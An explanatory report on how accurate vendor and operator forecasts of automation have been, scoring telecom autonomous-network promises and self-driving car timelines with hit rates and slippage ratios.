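# How reliable vendor roadmaps have been as forecasts of automation in infrastructure

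## What is a vendor roadmap, and how can it be scored as a forecast?

Companies that sell automation often announce when it will be ready. A carmaker names the year its cars will drive themselves, or a telecom equipment maker names the year a network will run without engineers. Buyers, and sometimes governments, plan around these dates. Each date is a forecast, and once it has passed, anyone can compare it with what happened.

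On 16 August 2016, for example, the carmaker Ford announced its "intent" to have a high-volume, fully autonomous vehicle in commercial operation in 2021, in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service. *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (Electrek, 2016) reprinted the full press release. The car would have no steering wheel or pedals and would reach Level 4 on the industry's scale of driving automation, meaning it would need no human driver within set conditions.

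No such car went into service in 2021. In October 2022 Argo AI, a self-driving company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, shut down. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off" (Fortune, 2022). Ford also cancelled its plans for fully self-driving cars that year, according to Transport Topics, and one of its executives called the task "harder than putting a man on the moon". In December 2026 Ford announced its most capable driver-assistance system so far, for a pickup due in 2027, but a driver will still have to supervise it (Levin, *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*).

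### What counts as a roadmap

A vendor roadmap is a supplier's public statement that a product or a level of automation will arrive by a given date. A statement with no date, such as "in the coming years", cannot be scored. Suppliers can also word the same plan more or less firmly. Ford described its plan as an intention in a press release, but wrote on its website that it "will have a fully autonomous vehicle in operation by 2021". Someone who quotes the press release will judge Ford more leniently than someone who quotes the website. It seems best to count both kinds of statement as forecasts, record which are hedged, and check later whether the hedged dates were more accurate.

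An internal target, a date managers set for their own staff, resembles a roadmap but needs separate treatment. Managers may choose a date they only half expect to meet, because a tight deadline keeps the work moving, so a missed target is weak evidence about what they believed. The target becomes a roadmap when the company publishes it.

A financial forecast is a company's estimate for investors of its future revenue, profit or spending. A company can meet its revenue forecast without any new automation by selling more of the old product. Financial forecasts get mixed up with roadmaps on earnings calls, where an executive may give a sales outlook and a date for a new technology within a minute of each other, but only the technology date is a roadmap.

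A trade body's vision describes where a whole industry should go, and no single company is accountable for it. TM Forum, a trade body for telecom operators and their suppliers, published a vision for networks that configure, repair and tune themselves. *Cross-Industry Autonomous Networks* (2019) describes what would be "necessary and achievable within approximately 3 years". This is hard to score because TM Forum did not say what level of automation networks would reach in that time. The dated stages in its plan concern its own specifications and tests, ending with the start of level verification by the end of 2021.

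Suppliers help write and sponsor such documents. An employee of Futurewei, the American research arm of the equipment maker Huawei, co-wrote the 2019 vision. Huawei and another Chinese equipment maker, ZTE, sponsored a later TM Forum guide, Ramsay and Alusha's *Autonomous Networks Implementation Guide* (2025). A vision can therefore express suppliers' hopes without committing any one supplier to anything, so a scorer should record it separately from company roadmaps.

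A scoring table also needs a column for buyers' targets. In *The whole telecoms industry can learn from CSPs*, Serberis (2024) counted fourteen telecom operators that had announced, over two years, an intention to reach Level 4 "in some of their operations" by 2025. Because of the word "some", a single automated job could meet that target.

Infrastructure here means telecom networks, roads, railways, ports, mines and power systems, as well as factories and warehouses that run on the same kind of equipment, such as sensors, industrial controllers and mobile robots. Most of this equipment is expensive and lasts for many years, and its failures can injure people or cut off a service. Buyers therefore replace it piece by piece, and wide use can come long after a working prototype. The same tests apply to the dated forecasts that AI developers publish about systems that would do research.

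### Two scales from 0 to 5

Many roadmaps promise a level of automation rather than a product. Most of these promises use either a scale for driving or one for telecom networks.

SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers, defines the driving scale in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018). iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* carries the 2021 edition, which SAE issued jointly with the international standards body ISO. The scale separates the driving task (steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it) from the fallback, which is what must happen when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over when the system prompts them, and may get only several seconds' notice. At Level 4 the system handles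 the fallback itself, for example by switching on the hazard lights, pulling onto the shoulder and parking.

The telecom scale divides network operations into five activities: noticing what is happening, analysing why, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision, and setting the goal (the industry calls this "intent"). For each level, TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) assigns each activity to people, systems, or both.

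| Level | Driving (SAE) | Telecom networks (TM Forum, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person does all the driving | People do every changing task; the system helps with monitoring |
| 1 | The system steers or controls speed | The system carries out particular repetitive subtasks |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the driver supervises | The system runs some equipment by fixed rules |
| 3 | The system does the whole driving task in set conditions; a person takes over on request | The system adjusts itself in certain parts of the network; people share analysis and decisions |
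| 4 | The system does the whole task in set conditions and handles its own fallback | The system notices, analyses, decides and acts in selected scenarios; people share in setting the goal |
| 5 | As Level 4, on any road a human driver could manage | The system does everything, in all scenarios |

TM Forum modelled its levels on SAE's, "for easy understanding and consensus", as it wrote in 2019. The shared numbers make the scale easy to grasp, but they can also mislead readers, because Level 4 doesn't mean the same thing on both scales.

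Level 4 on the driving scale requires the car to handle emergencies without help from anyone inside, whereas Level 4 on the telecom scale still has people on call. TM Forum expects human-machine collaboration to continue until Level 5. In its design for Level 4 fault management, people still visit sites to repair hardware and review high-risk commands.

The scales also grade different things. SAE grades a driving feature within its operating conditions, such as a robotaxi service in one city centre. TM Forum grades a "scenario", which is one kind of work in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. Telecoms Tech News (2026) reported that Australia's NBN Co earned a validated score of 4.0 in June 2026 for handling atmospheric ducting (weather that bends radio signals) in its fixed wireless network. That score does not show how autonomous the rest of NBN Co's operations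 are. The telecom standard in iTecSpec's *Concepts and background* describes autonomy as harder to achieve in all scenarios than in certain ones, and harder across network domains than within a single domain.

SAE and telecom levels are also assigned differently. An SAE level records the role the designers gave the system, regardless of how well it performs on the road. A telecom level is a score from a weighted questionnaire and can be a fraction. In TM Forum's 2024 pilot, operators averaged 2.8 for fault management in the radio network and 2.5 in the core network. An operator that promises Level 4 may be promising to automate only one maintenance job, while a carmaker that promises Level 4 is promising to remove the driver in at least some places.

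Even on a single scale, scores depend on who does the measuring, so each score should be reported with the measurer's name. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that 21% of respondents to a 2026 TM Forum survey put their companies at Level 3 or above overall. TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3. The article also cites an Accenture study that found 79% of operators still at Level 0 or 1, which is hard to reconcile with TM Forum's placement. IBM, using TM Forum's definitions, found that 6% of operators reported Level 4. TM Forum has concluded that its own evaluation tool is too subjective.

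### Capability, launch and spread

Even when a roadmap clearly states the level of automation, its date could refer to capability, when the system can do the task; launch, when the first paying customers use it; or spread, when it is in wide use.

Ford's 2016 sentence contained all three. "SAE level 4-capable" was a claim about capability, "in commercial operation" about launch, and "high-volume" about spread. *Ford Sets a Date for Its Autonomous Vehicle Future* (Alexander, 2016) noted that Ford expected several more years to pass after 2021 before individuals could buy such a car. The summary "Ford promised self-driving cars by 2021" omits most of these distinctions. To score a claim about spread, the scorer also needs a threshold, such as half of new sales, and should choose it before looking at the outcome.

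### Hit rate and slippage ratio

The hit rate is the share of dated forecasts that suppliers met, as worded, by their date. If a supplier made ten forecasts that have come due and met four, its hit rate is 40%. The measure is easy to understand but rather crude, because a product that arrives a month late counts the same as one that never arrives, and a supplier can raise its hit rate by promising only what it has nearly finished.

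The slippage ratio measures how far off a date was:

slippage ratio = time the event actually took ÷ time the supplier said it would take

The ratio is the actual time to launch divided by the forecast time, both measured from the date of the statement. If a supplier states in January 2019 that its system will launch in January 2021, and it launches in January 2027, the forecast was 24 months and the actual time was 96, so the ratio is 96 ÷ 24 = 4. A ratio of 1 means the launch was exactly on time, and a ratio below 1 means the forecast was too cautious. The hit rate doesn't separate these two cases because it counts both early and on-time launches as hits.

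The score divides the time a product took by the time the vendor promised, because the same delay matters more on a short forecast than on a long one. A six-year delay is an enormous error on a two-year forecast, which scores 4, and a modest one on a thirty-year forecast, which scores 1.2. However, very short forecasts can produce alarming ratios. A product promised in one month that takes four also scores 4, though few buyers would care. It therefore helps to report the length of the forecast next to the ratio.

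The ratio also depends on which milestone is scored. If the same imaginary supplier had a system that could do the job in January 2021 but no paying customer until 2027, its ratio would be 1 for capability and 4 for launch. People who disagree about whether the supplier was right might then be disagreeing about which milestone it meant.

### Three traps in scoring

The forecasts people remember are not a fair sample. People still discuss Ford's 2021 promise largely because it failed, and Elon Musk's repeated dates for driverless Teslas are famous for the same reason. Suppose suppliers made 100 forecasts and met 60. If commentators remember 30 of the 40 misses but only 6 of the 60 hits, the hit rate among remembered forecasts is 6 out of 36, or 17%, rather than 60%. A list drawn from a supplier's own publicity can have the opposite bias, because suppliers are more likely to publicize the dates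 they met.

The scorer should set the rule for collecting forecasts before checking any outcomes, so that the outcomes don't influence which forecasts are included. One such rule is to take every dated statement in a company's press releases over five years. The scorer also has to decide how to count repeats. If a company makes the same promise every January for ten years, the scorer could count ten forecasts, but they are hardly ten independent tests of the company's judgment.

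Leaving out unresolved forecasts because they have no arrival date can make a roadmap look more reliable than it was, since this excludes the most delayed products. For example, a roadmap might contain five forecasts, each for two years ahead. Three products arrived, with slippage ratios of 1, 1.5 and 2. The other two have not arrived after eight years, so their ratios are at least 4. Without those two, the hit rate is one in three and the median ratio is 1.5. With them, the hit rate is one in five and the median is 2. The scorer can calculate this median before the last two products arrive, because it will be 2 however late they are.

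Ford's 2016 forecast belongs in this group. Ford set a deadline of the end of 2021, about 64 months away. By December 2026, about 124 months had passed since the forecast, so the slippage ratio is at least 1.9. It may never have a final value because Ford cancelled the plan.

A forecast should enter the hit rate when it falls due, whether or not it came true. Claims Journal's *Ford Will Offer Its First Eyes-Off Driver-Assistance System in 2028* (2026) reports that Ford said in January 2026 it would sell a Level 3 system in 2028, for use on certain highways. If Ford delivers in 2027 and a scorer counts that hit at once, but waits until the end of 2028 to record other companies' failures, the reported hit rate will be too high in the meantime.

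Definition drift happens when a promised term changes meaning between the forecast and the claim that the forecast came true. It can cause a missed forecast to be scored as a hit, even though the machine hasn't changed. Everyday words are the most prone to it. SAE International declined to use "driverless vehicle" in its 2018 standard because people widely misused it for cars that still needed a driver for all or part of a trip. A supplier that had promised "driverless" cars could therefore declare success with a car that needed someone at the wheel.

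Official definitions also change. In 2019 TM Forum described Level 3 as "intent-based" management, in which the operator states a goal and the system works out how to meet it. By 2024 it described Level 3 in terms of programmable policies. Its description of Level 2 changed from closed loops "based on AI model" to closed loops that follow fixed rules. A network could therefore qualify for a level in 2024 with technology that might not have met the 2019 definition.

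Level 4 did not get easier in the same way. Both versions divide the work between people and systems identically at that level, and both limit Level 4 to selected scenarios. If anything, TM Forum made it harder in 2024 by asking for end-to-end automation of the network control centre's work in high-value scenarios, and a single site visit when an engineer has to go out. The risk at Level 4 is that a supplier forecasts an "autonomous network" and later points to one validated scenario as proof.

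A scorer can guard against both kinds of drift by recording the exact promise and the definition in force on the day of the forecast, and later checking whether the result satisfies that text.

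## Have telecom networks become as autonomous as their suppliers forecast?

Telecom networks are more autonomous than when suppliers began advertising "self-driving" ones, but the change has come later and less evenly than the industry forecast. Several operators now let software handle particular jobs, such as saving power at radio sites, with little human help. Most still rate their operations as a whole around the middle of the 0-to-5 autonomy scale or below it. Judging the forecasts takes some care because suppliers seldom put dates on their boldest claims. Most of the dated promises come from operators, which buy the equipment, and the evidence about outcomes comes largely from the operators' own ratings.

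### How a network runs itself

An autonomous network runs in what engineers call a closed loop. Software measures how the equipment is performing, diagnoses anything that looks wrong, chooses and makes a change, then measures again to see whether the change helped. In IBM's description, the operator sets a desired condition and the system adjusts the network whenever the measurements drift from it.

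*Rakuten Mobile reaches Level 4 autonomy for RAN energy efficiency*, an article in the company's own magazine, Rakuten Today, describes one such loop at the Japanese mobile operator. Software tracks each radio site's traffic and how users move. When a site has no customers, at night for example, the software lowers its transmitting power or switches it off, and restores it as soon as someone connects. A separate monitor tracks delay, data speed and connection stability so that the system can correct changes that harm service. Rakuten says this cut energy use by 20%.

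Operators often keep a person involved at some point in an automated process. Michael Hanson, a senior director at the American operator Verizon, told IBM that staff still make the decisions whose results the company cannot yet predict. Once the data show that an action works reliably, Verizon lets the software take it and monitors the result, so its network becomes autonomous one action at a time.

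Rakuten's loop operates only within the radio network, which is one "domain". *Autonomous networks* (McElligott, 2021), a TM Forum survey report, lists the main domains as access (the link to the customer), edge (computing placed near the customer), transport (the links that carry traffic between sites) and core (the central systems). In the design TM Forum promotes, each domain runs its own loop. A service loop above them coordinates several domains, and further loops connect services to the operator's business systems and to customers.

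If a hospital's video link starts to stutter, the radio, transport and core loops might each detect a symptom and adjust their own equipment without removing the cause. The service loop has to combine their measurements, find where the fault began and request action from one domain. It then has to check the hospital's connection, because the video may still fail even when every machine along the way appears to be working.

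Operators find automation across domains the hardest step. In the survey behind TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, 60% of respondents rated it very challenging and another 35% somewhat challenging. TM Forum blames old habits and the old systems that operators still have in every domain. Data problems add to the difficulty, with 61% calling poor data quality very challenging and 45% saying the same of data locked in separate stores.

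Having several suppliers makes faults harder to trace. Ibrahim Gedeon, technology chief of the Canadian operator TELUS, recalled in 2021 that a fault used to involve one supplier. After operators began moving network functions into software, he was "averaging three to eight vendors per issue". Common interfaces would help, but operators told McElligott that too few suppliers support TM Forum's interfaces. Suppliers answered that customers don't ask for them. A TM Forum survey gave some support to this, finding that only 24% of operators' requests to suppliers explicitly required the interfaces.

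Network change management, which ranges from setting up a service to upgrading equipment, is the weakest area of automation and the one where mistakes do the most damage. Bain, a consultancy that works with TM Forum, analysed the scores that 45 operators gave themselves between 2024 and 2026, and this area averaged 1.9 out of 5. TM Forum attributes the overwhelming majority of outages to human error during this work, so operators have equally strong reasons to automate it and to be nervous about doing so.

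### AT&T's 75%

The American operator AT&T made the industry's most precise promise, and has the best claim to have kept one. In December 2014 it set a goal of virtualising 75% of its network by 2020 (Burt, *AT&T Aims to Virtualize 75 Percent of Network by 2020*, 2014). Virtualising a network function means replacing a custom-built device with software on a standard computer. This makes automation easier, because a program can reconfigure software more readily than hardware, but a virtualised network may still need people to run it.

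AT&T slightly exceeded its 2015 target, virtualizing 5.7% of its network against a goal of 5%, according to its *Powering Ahead with our Software-Centric Network Transformation in 2016* (2016). Later figures are harder to reconcile. IEEE ComSoc's *2019 Open Network Summit* (2019) put the total at 65% at the end of 2018, but an AT&T executive also gave 65% for the end of 2019, in a company blog post quoted in Fierce Network's *AT&T on target for virtualizing 75% of its network by 2020*. In January 2020, the company published both 65% and 71% within a week, according to SDxCentral (2020). Its technology chief, Andre Fuetsch, explained the slowdown in 2019 by saying, "We left all the hard stuff for last."

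AT&T also changed the wording of the goal, from 75% of "our network" in 2016 to 75% of "our network functions" in *Delivering On Our SDN Promise*, and then to 75% of "our core network functions" by early 2020. The deadline changed from "by 2020" to "by the end of 2020". In September 2020 AT&T announced that it had reached the goal, which SDxCentral described as either three months early or nine months late. Measured from December 2014, the slippage ratio is about 0.96 for a deadline at the end of 2020 and about 1.1 for one at the start. Either ratio is very good for a forecast made almost six years ahead.

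The outcome is less certain than the date, because AT&T did the measuring and did not make clear what it was counting. Grant Lenahan, an analyst at Appledore Research, complained in IEEE ComSoc's *LightCounting* (2021) that it was unclear what exactly AT&T had virtualised, and said that most operators use percentages to make their results look better. The article also reports that AT&T employees said in 2019 and 2020 that suppliers' proprietary boxes were still in the company's buildings. But Roy Rubenstein, a consultant at the research firm LightCounting, thought AT&T had virtualised everything it meant to and would run the remaining 25% until it wore out.

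AT&T's finance chief said the programme was saving about 10% of network operating costs in 2020, after cuts of about 6% in each of the previous five years. AT&T seems to have met the target by its own measure, though nobody outside the company checked the result. This was also an unusually easy forecast to make, because AT&T was predicting its own spending on its own equipment. Lenahan expected the industry as a whole to take about two decades to virtualise, mainly because existing equipment lasts so long.

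### Self-driving networks, mostly without dates

Suppliers borrowed terms from the car industry. McElligott's 2021 report lists *The Self-Driving Network*, a 2017 paper by the American equipment maker Juniper, and Huawei's *Autonomous Driving Network Solution White Paper*, from May 2020. Such names may well shape what buyers expect, but they can't be checked as forecasts because they include no date by which networks would become autonomous.

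In the autumn of 2020 Tareq Amin, technology chief of the operator Rakuten Mobile, told a TM Forum event that the company was heading towards a Level 4 network, which would "no longer be a white paper" within two years (TelecomTV, *Rakuten Mobile CTO targets self-driving network within two years*). Rakuten had better reason for confidence than most operators. It had launched its 4G network only that April and designed its newer 5G network for automation, so it had few old systems to work around. In February 2021 Amin said Rakuten was 55% to 60% of the way there.

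Rakuten announced its first Level 4 result in February 2026, for saving energy in the radio network. That took about 64 months, against the 24 Amin had forecast, a slippage ratio of 2.7. The ratio understates the delay, because Amin's forecast was for a network and the result covers one task in one domain. Rakuten says it is working with TM Forum to reach Level 4 in other domains, and a team of 400 engineers still manages the infrastructure. Rakuten had perhaps the easiest starting position of any operator and still missed by this much, so old equipment can't fully explain delays elsewhere.

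Amin's "55% to 60%" can't be scored because it comes with no definition of 100%. Most of the difficulty could also lie in the remaining 40%, as it did in the last quarter of AT&T's programme.

### The 2023 manifesto

TM Forum launched an Autonomous Networks Manifesto on 20 September 2023. Its signatories were 14 operators and 17 suppliers and consultancies, among them Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, IBM and Accenture (TM Forum, 2023). Only five operators committed to Level 4 by 2025: AIS of Thailand, China Mobile, the African group MTN, Orange and Telefónica. Orange committed to it only "for some processes". The suppliers promised to build and market products consistent with TM Forum's architecture and levels, but set no date. The usual summary, that 31 operators committed to Level 4 by the end of 2025, is therefore wrong about both how many signatories were operators and how many committed to that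 target.

Later accounts exaggerated the claim. Within a month, Light Reading's sponsored article *Autonomous Networks Industry Summit in Dubai* (2023) called the signatories "31 mainstream CSPs" (communications service providers, or operators). Heavy Reading's *Plotting a Course Toward Autonomous Operations* (2025) correctly described them as operators and vendors but wrongly said all 31 had committed to Level 4. *How autonomous operations can redefine CSP transformation*, from TCS, an Indian IT company that sells services to operators, called them "31 telco heavyweights" and gave their deadline as the end of 2025. A forecaster who believed the TCS version would think the industry had promised about six times as much as it did.

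At least four of the five operators can point to Level 4 work somewhere:

- China Mobile's subsidiaries in Henan and Guangdong announced scores of 4.0 in November 2025 for managing faults in their internet-protocol networks.
- AIS has a score of 4.0 for saving energy in the radio network, though its November 2025 scores for fault management were 3.8 in the radio network and 3.6 in the core.
- Telefónica's Brazilian business, Vivo, has a TM Forum certificate for planning and creating its transmission network.
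- An Orange executive told IBM in 2025 that its service for linking companies' offices over software-managed connections runs at Level 4.

Telefónica and China Mobile missed their Level 4 commitments if those are read as promises about whole networks. Le Maistre reports in *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking* (2026) that Telefónica was still aiming for Level 4 in August 2026 and had written the goal into its plan for 2026 to 2030, so its slippage ratio is already about 1.3. Bain reported in 2025 that China Mobile had finished Level 4 trials and planned a nationwide deployment over the following three years, which suggests completion in 2028. Orange's hedged commitment appears to have been met, but the hedge made it easier to keep and much less informative.

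Bain reported that Google Fiber, an American broadband operator, had an even more ambitious goal of reaching Level 5 on its backbone network by the end of 2025. No carrier has yet reached Level 5, according to a Rakuten Today article written after February 2026.

### What operators expected, and where they put themselves

Surveys cover a broader range of operators than the promises of a few leaders. McElligott's survey, from the first quarter of 2021, covered operators from 42 companies or divisions. Asked whether their companies would deploy large-scale, fully autonomous networks run by AI within ten years, 54% said "definitely", 34% thought it possible and perhaps likely, 11% were doubtful and 1% said no. A year earlier, 63% of respondents to a TM Forum survey saw no clear path to full autonomy.

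The same report covers which levels operators hoped to introduce within three years for each of three areas: running equipment, services and the business. Level 3 was the most common answer for equipment and services, and a significant share expected Level 4 in all three. McElligott was more cautious. He saw reason for optimism about Level 3 in several domains but warned that Level 4 might be a struggle, because old systems would persist and automation would have to extend into partners' networks.

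Later surveys asked similar questions. A 2024 study by Capgemini, a consultancy, asked about 2028. IBM and TM Forum surveyed 200 executives in six countries in 2025. Accenture surveyed 250 executives in January and February 2026, and Fierce Network's *Accenture* gives the detailed results. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade body, published its findings in 2026, and TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence* summarises them. TM Forum's March 2026 report draws on 125 people at 80 companies.

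| Study | Where operators said they were | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| McElligott, early 2021 | A little over 40% of the way to their goals | Two-thirds of the way to full autonomy in five years |
| Capgemini, January 2024 | | 61% hope for Level 3 or above by 2028; 16% expect Level 4, 1% Level 5 |
| IBM, 2025 | 28% at Level 3 or above, including 6% at Level 4; average 1.9 | 22% at Level 4 by 2028 |
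| Accenture, early 2026, in Fierce Network | 79% at Level 0 or 1 | 22% at Level 4 and 10% at Level 5 by 2030 |
| GSMA Intelligence, 2026, in TelecomLead | More than two-thirds no higher than Level 2 | Most expect Level 4 around 2030 |
| TM Forum, March 2026, in Fierce Network | 21% at Level 3 or above, against 19% a year earlier | |

The two 22% figures come from separate studies. IBM's respondents were looking three years ahead, to 2028, and Accenture's were looking to 2030. The agreement is a coincidence, and if anything Accenture's respondents were more pessimistic, since they expected to reach the same share two years later.

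The 2021 expectations look too high so far. Two-thirds of the way to full autonomy would be a score of about 3.3 if the steps between levels were equal, which they surely aren't. IBM's average in 2025 was 1.9. The comparison is crude, but the gap is too large for that to matter. The ten-year forecast runs to 2031, but confidence in it seems to have fallen. Over half of the 2021 respondents were sure of fully autonomous networks by 2031, while only 10% of Accenture's respondents expected Level 5 by 2030. The questions and samples differ, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

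The target dates have also slipped. In 2021 the most common hope was to reach Level 3 by 2024. According to a 2023 press release carried by Total Telecom, 70% of operators expected to reach Level 3 or above by 2025. In Capgemini's survey a few months later, 61% hoped to do so by 2028. TM Forum's figure of 21% for 2026 shows why the dates had to move. Across these surveys, the industry stayed about as optimistic but kept postponing the deadline.

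### A contested yardstick

TM Forum's rise from 19% to 21% is too small to count as evidence of progress. With 125 respondents, chance alone could shift such a figure by about seven percentage points either way, even if TM Forum had picked them at random. The other surveys also disagree on the starting point. In 2021 McElligott wrote that no operator still worked at Level 1. Five years later Accenture put 79% at Level 0 or 1, though the industry is unlikely to have gone backwards.

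Accenture's full report, *The network that thinks for every customer* (2026), does little to settle this. It leaves out the 79% and places most operators in the "intermediate stages" of the scale. It says one in three expect to reach Levels 4 to 5 by 2030, which fits the earlier 22% and 10%. But it labels those levels "conditional to highly autonomous", which are TM Forum's names for Levels 3 and 4. The 79% came from an interview with Tejas Rao, an Accenture managing director, and is better treated as an executive's summary than as a published result.

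TM Forum responded to this confusion with the Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Tool, a scoring tool it has since admitted is subjective. Operators use it to rate one kind of work at a time, and TM Forum validates some of the results. Bain found about 40 validated and published assessments, from 13 operators. The average score on tested uses was 3.7 in 2025, up by about 1.1 points in a year, but Bain judged most operators to be at Level 1 or 2 across all their work.

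Both findings can be true because operators choose what to test. They tend to begin with the easier jobs, and in Bain's data energy saving and service assurance each average 3.9, while change management averages 1.9. The yearly rise could partly reflect changes in which operators and jobs were sampled. The sample included no North American operators.

The forecasts have also narrowed. Amin spoke in 2020 of a Level 4 network, and the five operators committed in 2023 to Level 4 "autonomous networks". TM Forum now introduces its March 2026 report by saying that operators are validating Level 4 "in specific network domains". This is consistent with its definition of Level 4, which always allowed for selected scenarios, but omitting that qualifier can mislead. Fierce Network's article on Accenture lists China Mobile, Vivo and the Malaysian operator DNB as having "rolled out Level 4 networks",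 though Vivo's certificate covers the planning of one part of its network.

Suppliers have helped fund much of this literature. Huawei and ZTE sponsored TM Forum's 2025 guide, and the software companies Amdocs and Pegasystems sponsored the webinar that presented the March 2026 findings, TM Forum's *Assessing CSPs' progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026). The 2021 survey report also had sponsors and closes with an article by Futurewei, although TM Forum says the research was fully independent. IBM and Accenture, which both signed the manifesto, sell automation to operators. Yet these same organisations published most of the unflattering numbers. Companies that sell automation have reasons to describe the industry both as behind and as about to catch up, so sponsorship doesn't bias every figure in the same direction. Forecasts of rapid gains deserve more suspicion than low ratings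 of current automation.

### Faster progress since late 2025

Some of the low scores may reflect operators' choices. Roberto Kung, a senior vice president at Orange's consulting arm Sofrecom, told IBM that it makes no sense "to force Level 4 everywhere". IBM found that many domains stop at Level 3 because the extra return from Level 4 doesn't justify the cost of better data or the regulatory trouble. An operator that stops there may be running its network sensibly, but anyone predicting Level 4 by a given year should have allowed for buyers who didn't want it.

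The stronger argument for the optimists is that progress has recently sped up. In its March 2026 report, TM Forum described earlier work as "tinkering at the edges" and reported significant change from the second half of 2025. It credits AI agents, which are programs that reason through several steps and carry out the result. Older automation follows rules engineers wrote in advance. In November 2025 TM Forum presented 37 certifications for progress towards Level 4. AIS raised its validated score for radio fault management from 3.2 to 3.8 between October 2024 and November 2025.

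Operators also report practical gains. China Mobile says that reaching Level 4 in its network operations centres cut back-office maintenance labour by more than 30% and the average time to repair faults and resolve complaints by 30%. The Indonesian operator Telkomsel reduced lost wireless traffic by 12.6% in a trial of AI-driven prediction in the east of the country, though repair times fell by only 6%. During a winter storm in January 2026, the American operator T-Mobile used its automated network to make around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected. These figures come from the operators, but they describe effects on cost and service, which are harder to dispute than autonomy levels and a better guide to what a buyer would get.

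Accenture said in its August 2026 report that the 250 executives it surveyed in January and February would probably be more optimistic if asked again, because AI agents had advanced so quickly since then. That is plausible, so the early 2026 figures may not be a ceiling. In TM Forum's survey, almost a third of respondents had already introduced generative AI into network operations, though most were still planning.

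So far, however, agents have sped up some steps of the loop more than others. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026), published in November, reports that operators are deploying agents to analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, but that letting them decide and act without people remains the "longer-term ambition". A network whose agents only recommend actions is closer to Level 3 than Level 4, however good their diagnoses. According to Pearce, the obstacle is that operators need to show what an agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits.

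In September 2026, TM Forum, which had promoted autonomy for seven years, urged operators to limit their AI agents' authority and verify their actions (Daws, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*, 2026).

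## How did self-driving timelines turn out?

Most of the well-known dates for driverless cars were wrong, often by a factor of two or more. But in late 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities, and a few software-driven trucks haul freight in Texas. Several of the companies that promised such vehicles have given up.

Self-driving forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of telecom autonomy, because a taxi either has someone at the wheel or it doesn't. Companies supply most of the counts of cars, rides and miles, but regulators in some states collect their own.

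### Eight promises from 2015 to 2018

The table lists eight prominent promises by carmakers and ride companies. Each deadline is the last day of the year named. Where nothing has arrived, the slippage ratio uses December 2026 as the end date, so it is a minimum.

| Who and when | What the company promised | Due | What happened | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Cars, February 2015 | 100 self-driving cars with customers on chosen roads around Gothenburg | 2017 | Families got test cars that they had to supervise; Volvo moved the goal to 2021 and missed it again | At least 4.1 |
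| Renault-Nissan, January 2016 | "More than 10 vehicles with autonomous drive technology", with some able to cross city intersections unaided | 2020 | Nissan sold several models with driver assistance (Level 2); the intersection feature did not arrive | At least 2.2 |
| BMW, with Intel and Mobileye, July 2016 | "Highly and fully automated driving" in series production | 2021 | BMW offered Level 3 in Germany in 2024, but no Level 4 car | At least 1.9 |
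| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" car in a ride service | 2021 | Ford cancelled the plan in 2022 | At least 1.9 |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous fleets providing "the majority of Lyft rides" | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving unit to Toyota in 2021 | At least 2.0 |
| Uber, November 2017 | Up to 24,000 Volvo cars for a self-driving fleet | 2021 | Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 | At least 2.2 |
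| GM's Cruise, November 2017 | A commercial launch "at scale" in dense cities | 2019 | Paid driverless rides began in San Francisco in 2022 and stopped in 2023; GM ended funding in 2024 | At least 4.3 |
| Waymo, May 2018 | A ride service around Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat | 2018 | The service opened on time with people at the wheel; the public got driverless rides in October 2020 | 4.0 |

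None of the eight companies met its promise as worded. The median ratio is at least 2.2, and it will rise if the overdue cars still don't arrive. However, people remember these promises partly because they failed, so the hit rate across all the companies' dated statements is probably higher than zero.

The results also look better when each milestone is judged separately. BMW's wording covered both "highly" automated driving, roughly Level 3, and "fully" automated driving. Its Level 3 system took 92 months, 1.4 times the forecast of 66. Cruise carried its first paying driverless passengers after about 55 months, 2.2 times the forecast of 25, but never came close to operating "at scale". Renault-Nissan did best on the vaguest part of its promise, since a car that keeps its lane under supervision can be described as having "autonomous drive technology".

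Uber planned to buy ordinary cars and add its own software, which made it as much a buyer as a seller. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Crowe, writing in The Robot Report that month, was already unsure whether the purchase would go ahead.

### Why a demonstration comes years before a service

Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, sent a blind man through Austin alone in one of its cars in October 2015. It opened its first driverless service to the public five years later. One successful trip is enough for a demonstration, but a service has to complete millions with hardly a serious crash.

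The second step can take a long time. American drivers are involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at random at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A company would therefore need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Each major change to the software also weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

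Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can compare its cars with human drivers on injuries sooner than on deaths. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo did the analysis itself, over five metropolitan areas. A fleet still had to drive for years before anyone could make such a claim with confidence, and the timelines promised in 2016 left little time for that.

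In May 2017, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, forecast that drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. He then said the hard part was making a car work more than 99.9% of the time, because nobody would sleep in a car that crashed once in a thousand trips.

### Waymo

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is harder to judge than Ford or Uber. It runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States but missed its most striking numerical targets.

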